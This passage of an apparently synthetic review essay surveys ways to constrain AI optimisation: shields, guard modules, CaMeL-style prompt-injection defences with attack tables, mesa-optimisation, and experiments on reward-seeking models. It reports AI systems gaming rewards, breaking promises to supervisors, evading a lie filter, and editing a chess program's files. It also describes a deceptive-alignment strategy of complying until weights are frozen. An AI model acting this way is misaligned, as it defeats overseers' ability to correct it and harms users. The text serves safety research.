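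A second test used a text adventure game with labelled ethical violations. With a 10% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the average reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0. The overseers in both tests judged the proposed action without calculating what the agent could still achieve afterwards. Both tests therefore evaluated a penalty inspired by attainable utility preservation and don't establish whether Turner's original measure would work for language models.

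*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measured how often agents that share a code repository cause harmful side effects. Agents were supposed to send requests for changes to each other's files through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, they often did each other favours, some of which broke the work of an absent team. In tasks where such harm was possible, 43.7% of completed favours caused it, even though each change could have been made safely. Harm to the absent team did not affect the agents' rewards, and by default the agents didn't know about it. An impact penalty would therefore help only if it measured effects on that team's work.

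### When the safety measures are wrong

The main objection to ranking safety first is that the agent can only rank what someone has measured. A measure of truthfulness or low impact learned from examples has the same gaps as anything else learned from training data. Nayebi accepts much of this and describes the remaining problem as one of data coverage and evaluation quality.

Ranking can make the problem worse, because the agent optimises the top measures hardest and so is most likely to exploit their mistakes. Measuring individual statements accurately isn't enough either. The support chatbot could say that some customers have recently had problems with their accounts, which is true but might worry a user whose own account is fine. Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, but wasting ten minutes of a user's time may not count as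 irreversible.

A pass-or-fail filter reduces the pressure on the safety measure, since an agent gains nothing by exceeding the pass mark. But an agent maximising the task reward can still choose an unsafe option that the filter wrongly passed, so it is still useful to limit how hard the system optimises. Suppose 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies are manipulative and have the highest engagement scores, and the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one passes is about 64%, and a maximiser will then send a manipulative reply. If the company instead picks at random from the best-scoring tenth of the replies that pass, the chance of sending a manipulative one falls to about 1%.

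The objection is much weaker where software can check a rule directly. *RLVP* (2026) tests this in training on system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that has just been refused. Agents rewarded only for results learned the tasks but broke the rules. *RLVP* reports that adding penalties brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. In another test, penalties cut harmful actions about sixfold, but the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without them, so that test is weak evidence about how much penalties reduce performance.

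Nayebi's terms differ in the same way. Software can record whether an agent waited for approval and test whether its off switch still works, so a designer doesn't have to learn those measures from examples. The designer can also use controls outside the model to block violations of these rules, instead of relying on the objective to deter them. Truthfulness and low impact are harder to check because that requires knowledge of the world the designer may not have.

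## A separate module that decides which actions are allowed

A control outside the model can block an action however much the agent would gain from it, so the designer doesn't have to balance a penalty against a reward. The agent still optimises as hard as before, but only among the actions the control allows. This works only if the control can recognise which actions to block, which it can do exactly for a water valve but much less well for a conversation.

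### Shielding

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a module a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build one from a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment, which describes everything that could happen after each action.

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

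Software works out the shield in advance:

1. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows.
2. It finds every state from which the agent can keep obeying the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
3. In each of these states, it permits only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. The level must stay below 100, so the shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, which could lower the level by 3 litres, so the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4. Both limits follow from the rule and the model, so the designer doesn't need to work them out.

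The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. The second arrangement works even with an agent whose policy no longer changes. But the agent may never learn to avoid the choices that the shield replaces, even if training penalises them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule, whatever it has learned. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The guarantee that the agent never breaks the rule assumes that the real environment fits the model and that the shield gets correct information about facts such as the water level. If a faulty pipe let in 5 litres per second, more than the model allows, the tank could overflow even though the shield worked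 as designed.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and a water tank. The shielded agents kept to the rules, did at least as well as unshielded ones and in most cases learned faster. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. These test settings are easy to model, but nobody has a comparable model of what a customer might do after reading a message.

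### GRACE and the therapy assistant

GRACE, which Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues describe in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), applies a similar idea to ethical rules. It divides each decision among three modules:

- The moral module uses explicit logical rules to work out which types of action are permissible.
- The decision-making module contains an existing AI agent, which picks the specific action that best serves its task within those types.
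- The guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

A "moral advisor", such as a human overseer or an expert committee, reviews what the system does and supplies corrections.

The paper's main example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It should protect private information and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority.

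A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module permits only actions that protect it. The decision-making module can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses nothing, and allows it. The advisor then flags that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. In response, the moral module adds a third rule, to report such risks, and ranks it above the privacy rule.

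A second message is the same, except that the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules now apply. Reporting outranks privacy but is not ranked against the patient's wishes, so the moral module permits either course. The decision-making module chooses to call for help, and the guard checks that the number to be dialled is an emergency number.

Mistakes are easier to trace in this design than in a model's weights. The advisor can see which rule caused the failure and correct it without retraining anything. But the correction comes after the first patient has gone without help, and it resolves only the conflict the advisor saw. For the second message, the most serious decision goes back to the optimiser. If that optimiser favoured long conversations, it could keep the patient talking while still following their request and the rules.

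There are two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues were still developing the full system when they published. They planned to measure later how reliably it follows its rules and how much it reduces performance. The therapy case therefore illustrates the design but provides no evidence that it works.

### Deciding what counts as a forbidden action

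GRACE's rules are about types of action, such as disclosing a patient's location, but an agent produces words, phone calls and requests to other software. Something has to decide whether a particular sequence of these outputs counts as a forbidden type of action. Jahn and colleagues treat this link between rules and behaviour as a central challenge. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's observation that "moving one's finger", "pulling the trigger" and "committing murder" can all describe the same movement.

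They write the question as whether

a ⊨ₛ φ,

meaning that action a, taken in state s, fits the description φ. The state matters because the same words can do different things. "She's at her usual place" reveals a patient's location to her brother but not to a stranger. The descriptions also apply to whole courses of action. Three messages that each mention a harmless detail might together give the location away, so the guard may have to predict where a conversation is going. Jahn and colleagues say that the check may be easy and exact in some applications and "probabilistic at best" in others.

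Checking an emergency number is relatively easy because the guard can look it up. For the support chatbot, software can count to twenty messages, but it can't reliably detect manipulation with a list of banned phrases. "There may be a problem with your account" can be manipulative or correct, depending on the conversation.

The moral module has the same difficulty before it applies any rule, because it must recognise from the patient's words that harm is foreseeable. A real patient might only hint at the kind of plan that the imaginary patient announces. If the module relies on a language model to recognise foreseeable harm, the formal logic that follows is no more reliable than that model.

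### Questioning the objective before acting

Chang's proposed layer would intervene before the agent starts looking for actions. In one of Chang's examples, a coding agent told to clean up a software repository deletes tests and inconvenient files, then reports success. A guard would need a rule that covers deleting tests. Chang's layer would instead examine the objective, checking how far ahead it takes consequences into account, whose interests it includes and which losses could not be undone.

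The layer has four components:

1. A transform rewrites the objective as U′ = T(U; H, R, I). U is the original objective, H the time horizon, R the people affected and I the irreversible losses.
2. An admissibility check looks for problems such as deception, coercion and the exclusion of affected people.
3. A controller resolves conflicts. It can let the agent pursue the revised objective, choose a reversible holding action, refer the case to people or refuse.
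4. A revision channel lets people update the rules, while protecting some of them from later change. Chang compares this protection to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens.

Chang argues that greater capability won't make this layer unnecessary, since optimising a fixed objective harder doesn't give a system the authority to question that objective. This is true of a pure optimiser but less clear for a language model trained on human deliberation, which might well ask whether the tests should be removed. Chang accepts that such a model can reason in ways that look wise, but notes that nothing guarantees this in unfamiliar situations.

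The paper leaves the formulas and experiments to later work. These are the hardest part, because the transform would have to determine who a request affects and what it might destroy. This is the interface problem again, except that the transform would have to classify a whole objective instead of one action.

### Fixing an agent's plan in code

The best measurements of a separate gate come from a narrower problem. Prompt injection is text from an outsider, for example in an email or on a web page, that gets an agent to follow instructions its user never gave. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and others introduced in 2025, prevents such text from supplying the agent with a new goal. It works as follows:

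1. A planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to use, in what order and under what conditions.
2. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and can check this against permission rules before each use of a tool.

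Suppose the support company asks an agent to summarise the day's complaints and send the summary to a manager. The program reads the complaints, has the second model summarise them and sends the result. A complaint with hidden instructions might spoil the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the customer list to someone else. Outside text could still change the data used in an approved step, and the permission rules address that risk. A rule could, for instance, forbid sending private data to anyone not already authorised to read it.

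According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, while keeping comparable task performance. Later tests show a larger drop in task performance.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examined systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough, because an agent treats a message from the agent above it as a trusted request. If that message includes text from a web page, the receiving agent's planning model reads the text as an instruction. The paper's multi-agent version sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

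They tested five models on 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo and ran 949 attack cases for each model and defence. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL on each agent | Tasks, multi-agent CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL on each agent | Attacks, multi-agent CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
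| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 fell for none of the attacks, down from more than a third, but it completed less than a third as many tasks as before. The newest models had a much smaller drop in completed tasks. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks it didn't refuse, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

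GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without any defence, so adding CaMeL reduced the tasks it completed by about 20 percentage points with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune. The benchmark may not include the strongest attacks, and entrants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested. The reason to use CaMeL with a model like GPT-5.5 is its guarantee against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

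Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search turns up something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its program. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, which the program used as if it were for the requested period.

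### More flexible versions

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trustworthy and who may see it, and hides untrusted text from the planning model. The planning model can ask a second model about the hidden text, and the answers can be limited to yes or no, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. This makes it very hard for an attacker to pass on an instruction. If the planning model does read untrusted text, fixed rules block it from taking consequential actions such as making a payment.

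With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules, and none did with them. The ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of harmless tasks across AgentDojo's four settings without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Some of this drop is intentional. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, the rules block the payment because an outsider could have written the file.

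The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote programs that anticipate what the screen might show. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

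Permission rules are also difficult to write for such agents, because the same click might log in or delete data, depending on what is under the pointer. Deceptive content on a page can therefore still make the agent take the wrong branch of an approved program. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each target, but neither check is guaranteed to work.

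All these defences protect the user's goal from outsiders, but not from a flawed goal in the planning model. If the support company's model has learned to stall customers who want to leave, it will write a program that stalls them, and the software will run it.

### Fixed rules and learned gates

A gate made of fixed rules always gives the same answer for the same facts, however a request is worded. Engineers can read the rules and sometimes prove things about them. But the rules can only use facts that software can establish exactly, such as a recipient's address or the source of a file. A learned gate, such as Scientist AI's guardrail, can assess vaguer matters, such as whether a reply is manipulative, but it makes mistakes that an attacker or an optimiser can search for.

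*AutoDojo* (2026) tests PIGuard, a learned filter that looks for injected instructions. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, the filter stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. When the attacks could adapt to the filter, 8.2% succeeded. Costa and colleagues tested another learned defence, in which the model itself first discards every tool the task doesn't need. This reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20, compared with zero for the fixed rules. The two papers used different models and attacks, so their results can't be compared precisely, but both suggest that a learned gate lets some attacks through.

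Fixed rules can also fail if the code that enforces them has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's software can miss some indirect influences and treat a value as trusted when it depended on untrusted data. None of the attacks they tested succeeded, but the stronger claim about all attacks holds only if the software tracks every influence correctly.

Designers can combine fixed rules with a learned gate. If the gate can only add restrictions, its mistakes can't override the fixed rules. The support company could use fixed rules for refunds and access to customer records, and a learned gate for the wording of replies. It would then have a firm guarantee about refunds and records, but only a probable one against manipulative replies.

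### Harmful options that no rule names

A module that blocks actions does not change the system's objective, so a strong optimiser will take the highest-scoring action that is still allowed. If the rules block 999 of 1,000 harmful actions but the last one outscores every harmless action, a maximiser will still choose it.

This could happen even with the water tank. If the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly empty, the agent can keep only a few litres in it, which obeys every rule about the valve and the water level but leaves the household with hardly any hot water. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did something similar when it evaded the filter meant to catch lies about failed bookings.

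One reply is to forbid outcomes instead of actions. The tank's designer only has to forbid an overflow, and the software finds every valve setting that could cause one, including those the designer would have missed. This covers unforeseen routes to a named harm if the model of the environment includes them, but it doesn't cover harms that nobody named, such as a lack of hot water.

Another approach is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. CaMeL works this way, since the agent can't take a step that isn't in the program. This is a strong defence against new kinds of action, but a permitted action can still do harm. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw only amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The rules allowed the change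 because the agent had never read the untrusted description of the payment.

A gate can also refer doubtful cases to a person. In *The Social Responsibility Stack*, Basir (2025) suggests releasing a model's output only if a measure of uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise sending it to human review or using a safe fallback. This should catch many options that are merely strange, but not those that the gate confidently misjudges, a limitation it shares with Scientist AI's predictor.

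GRACE and Chang's layer both rely on people to revise the rules as new failures appear. Like patching a proxy, this comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. The gate also has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that can edit the gate's code can remove the rules.

The strength of the objection depends mostly on how many options the agent needs. If a billing agent can only look up an invoice and refund up to $20, its designers can examine nearly everything it might do. If it can also write free text to customers, it has far more possible replies than anyone could examine, so limiting how hard it optimises will probably help more than adding more rules.

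## Goals that a constrained system may still learn

Limits on how hard a system optimises usually apply to the objective its designers wrote down, but a trained network may pursue a different one. Training selects a network for its outputs, and the same outputs could come from different goals, or from none. This objection applies to every design that works by changing the training objective, including the KL penalty, path-specific objectives, MONA and Nayebi's ranked terms.

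### How a network could acquire its own goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out the argument in detail. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a "mesa-optimiser", and its goal is a learned objective. Their argument has four premises:

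1. Some tasks favour search. A network can't store a good move for every chess position, but it can store a method for finding one.
2. Training is able to find a network that searches.
3. Training judges the network by its outputs and doesn't set its internal objective directly.
4. Many internal objectives lead to the same outputs in training but to different ones elsewhere.

If all four hold, a network can come out of training skilled at pursuing a goal that nobody chose.

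Hubinger and colleagues support the first premise with a simple model. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the number of remaining candidates. The network will face N situations that each need a different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of search whenever it runs, and spread the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

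(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of optimisation. Suppose that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best x is 1, and nearly all of the 5,000 or so bits per situation come from training. With 200 situations, the best x is 100, and the whole budget goes into building the search. The more varied the task, the more it pays to learn a general method.

The second premise is less certain. Training improves a network in small steps, and a partly formed search procedure may be no use. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but that researchers had a very poor understanding of when they would arise. They suggested making learned search less useful by keeping tasks narrow. They also suggested writing the search procedure in ordinary code and training the network only to predict the reward, though its predictions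 could still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

They illustrate the last two premises with an imagined robot that values sweeping dusty floors. It cleans well in training, but once deployed it might scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. Training may favour such proxy goals because they save computation. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain would avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

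### Goals learned from imitation

Quantilizers, KL penalties and best-of-n all start from a model that imitates people, so a goal acquired through imitation would already be in the base distribution. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that a mesa-optimiser can arise from next-word prediction as well as from reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this could happen because predicting people may require something like human judgment, including motives.

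*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the usual assistant as a random mix of personas inherited from pretraining. To fix this, it adds short first-person reflections to the pretraining documents, written by a model that follows a constitution. Later training then has to attach the assistant to this persona rather than assemble a new one. This is data curation, and it could provide a better model to apply the constraints to.

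A model trained to imitate human text won't necessarily make the choices a person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that models chose what to practise differently from people, and that telling them to act as human participants made little difference. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were trained much further after learning to imitate text, so the result doesn't show what imitation alone teaches. It is still a reason to check that a base model behaves like the people it stands in for.

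### Goals learned from reward

The evidence about reward is more direct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe their grader rewards, the grader being the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that wants to please the grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed:

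1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

In one task, the model could finish the coding only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often two versions of o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, broke the promise.

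| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the late version did what it believed the grader wanted rather than what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted. Its rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. These versions had no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method by training three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified whom each model had learned to please on short programming tasks.

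A trained model need not optimise its training reward, but these results suggest that some models learn to aim for it. Such a model would follow a constrained objective as long as it expected someone to apply it. Under MONA, for example, it might learn to seek the overseer's approval, and its behaviour without an overseer would be hard to predict. The experiment can't show whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or to protect some other goal.

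### Why fixed weights don't settle the matter

Fixing a model's weights at deployment stops the training reward from changing it further, but the model can still act on a goal it has already learned. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which fixed weights are even the cue for bad behaviour. They call it deceptive alignment, and it requires three things of the model:

- Its goal extends beyond the next update to its weights.
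- It knows that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

In one example, an agent moves around a grid in five rounds. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Its weights can change only after rounds one and two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the last three. The agent therefore does what training rewards until its weights can no longer change.

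Hubinger and colleagues think a long-range goal is most likely to develop if training calls for planning across episodes. Designs that ignore later outcomes should therefore make deceptive alignment less likely. These designs can't rule it out, because they only remove an incentive, as Farquhar and colleagues say of MONA.

A model with fixed weights can also keep learning from the text it is given. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can approximate many learning algorithms this way over a limited number of steps. A support chatbot with fixed weights could learn during a long conversation that hints about account problems keep the user talking, and use more of them.

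Their experiments are also relevant to whether limiting the training objective works. A model had to guess a hidden answer and could first request unreliable clues, each of which reduced the reward for a correct guess. Suppose the model is 80% sure of one of two answers, and each clue is right 70% of the time. One contrary clue wouldn't change its guess, so a system that looks only one step ahead would not request any. Two contrary clues would change it, and requesting two raises the chance of a correct guess to 82.6%. A system that plans further ahead will therefore request both if they reduce the reward by a small enough amount.

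Wu and colleagues found that models rewarded for the final result behaved most like an optimal planner, while those rewarded for immediate progress behaved most like a one-step rule. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast. This is encouraging for designs like MONA, since shortening the reward's horizon also shortened the horizon of the learned behaviour. But the tasks were tiny, and a large model might retain longer-term planning from earlier training.

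### Limits outside the model

Limits enforced by ordinary software, such as the twenty-message cap and the water-tank shield, hold regardless of what goal the model has learned. Limits on selection are more vulnerable to harmful goals. If the base model behind a quantilizer starts to pursue a harmful goal after deployment, the base distribution already contains the harm, so drawing even a single answer from it would be dangerous. Scientist AI's theorem covers hidden goals only by assuming that dangerous predictors are rare before training.

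External limits can fail too. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might exploit flaws in the software it runs on to escape modification. o3 has already edited a chess program's files to win. A learned gate is a trained network, so the objection applies to it as well. A gate made of fixed rules is safer in this respect if the model can't alter it.

### Can a system built by optimisation follow norms?

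*Agency and Architectural Limits* makes a more sweeping claim, which is that no amount of training can make such a system respond to norms. A rule forbids particular outputs, whereas a norm, such as not asserting things without evidence, also applies to cases that nobody listed. The paper sets two requirements for following norms:

- The system must treat some boundaries as not for sale. If it values accuracy at 100 points, it will give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction, so a high price isn't enough.
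- It must be able to stop because a boundary is at risk, and not because stopping scores higher. The paper's example is a pilot who stops trusting contradictory instruments while the autopilot carries on calculating.

The paper argues that a system can't meet these requirements if maximising an objective determines its every step. That is close to true by definition, so the argument depends on whether trained networks work this way. The paper's appendix gives a reason to doubt that they do. It accepts that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness but produced minds that work by their own logic and can refuse to maximise anything. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, could likewise select for reward and produce a network that doesn't calculate reward when it acts. The paper treats a trained refusal as just another weight in the reward function, but by the same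 reasoning a person's conscience would be another weight in fitness.

A network that has been optimised therefore doesn't necessarily optimise anything itself, but it may, as the late version of o3 shows, so researchers have to examine each network. The paper's test can't settle the question because, according to the paper, outside observers can establish that a system lacks the capacity for norms but never that it has this capacity. Under the test, flattery and invented citations prove that an AI lacks the capacity, while a person who does the same things has it but failed to use it.

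The paper also rejects lexicographic priority, arguing that the point at which a system turns to its second goal reveals a rate at which it would trade the first goal for the second. But a threshold doesn't imply such a rate, because if an agent must reach a set level of safety before it considers the task, no amount of task reward makes up for falling below that level.

The paper objects that filters and GRACE manage a system from outside and don't give it norms of its own. A company that wants to prevent an unauthorised refund can accept that, since the gate blocks the refund whether or not the system has such norms. The paper's warning about human reviewers is stronger. If a company gives reviewers too little time, they will check whether an output looks right instead of judging it, which would weaken any gate that refers doubtful cases to people.

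### Whether anyone can see the learned goal

Behaviour rarely identifies a goal, because different goals can produce the same actions. Wu and colleagues could identify which of several known strategies a model most resembled, but not the procedure it ran internally. Højmark and colleagues' method can detect one suspected goal, the pursuit of reward, but it doesn't list all of a model's goals. Models may also recognise such tests. When the grader's wishes conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user would prefer.

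Looking inside the network gives some further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was probably using that representation to earn reward.

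Written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* points out that it often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer, and that a model doesn't have to write down a strategy simple enough to carry out without reasoning.

### Storing what a system learns in a prompt

Developers could instead keep some of what a system learns out of its weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, from November 2026, tests a method that works as follows:

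1. A model attempts some tasks under a written prompt.
2. A stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt earns more reward, the software adds it to a pool of candidates and repeats the process.

The first model's weights never change, so a flawed reward can't train a new goal into them. Anyone can read the final prompt and delete the parts they object to.

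In one setting, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its links might be invalid. The grader read those criticisms, so the model could earn a higher score by leaving them out. After optimisation, another language model edited the prompts. The table shows average results.

| Prompt | Responses with the hack | True reward, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
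| Optimised, unedited | 47.0% | 0.392 |
| Edited with a description of this hack | 24.7% | 0.492 |
| Edited with a general definition of hacking | 43.4% | 0.412 |

The general edit barely helped because the editor didn't detect that an instruction to omit criticism was a hack. It lacked the information that users had asked for criticism. In the paper's two other settings, the general edit worked about as well as the specific one, so how much information an editor needs depends on the task.

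The prompts were also easier to monitor than written reasoning. On the word chains, a monitor read prompts that caused hacking more than 60% of the time. It caught 93% of the hacks if the stronger model had instructions to look for exploits, and 32% without those instructions, though the 32% comes from a single run. When the monitor read the reasoning of models that hacked equally often after reinforcement learning, it caught 1%. The comparison favours prompts, because the researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without reasoning about them.

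Reinforcement learning still earned more reward in two of the three settings, and a single prompt can hold only a limited amount of information. Editing could also leave traces of a hack. One edited prompt still included an instruction to use words such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The method is least useful for goals already in the weights. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so optimisation gained nothing by writing the hack into the prompt.

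### Whether different methods fail together

None of these methods is reliable alone, so developers combine them. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, they still fail together 10% of the time, and using ten methods is no safer than using one.

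Dung and Mai judged seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The table shows four of the methods. Representation engineering means finding and changing the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

| Would this defeat the method? | Human feedback (RLHF) | AI feedback | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay a high price for safety | No | No | No | Yes |
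| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Models become deceptively aligned early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Narrow bad training spreads to other behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judging work is hardly easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

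These are the two researchers' judgments, not experimental results, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable. For example, Scientist AI avoids deceptive alignment only if its training produces a system without goals, and nobody has shown that it does.

The cheap methods that companies already use share nearly all their weaknesses, so adding AI feedback to human feedback provides little extra protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method that fails under different conditions, even if it fails more often. They did not rate controls outside the model, but they consider such controls promising because these work so differently.

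The same reasoning applies to choosing which constraints to combine with fine-tuning. MONA changes the model's weights and relies on an overseer's judgment, so it shares at least two of fine-tuning's weaknesses. It can generalise dangerously, and it is less reliable when work is hard to judge. A permission rule in ordinary code has neither weakness, but it can fail for other reasons, such as a bug or a harm that nobody listed. Because its failures have different causes, it complements fine-tuning better than another round of similar training would.

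Even fine-tuning and a gate aren't fully independent. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, they would fail together 1% of the time. But if half of each one's failures came from a model that hides its goal in training and then looks for gaps in the gate, they would fail together at least 5% of the time.
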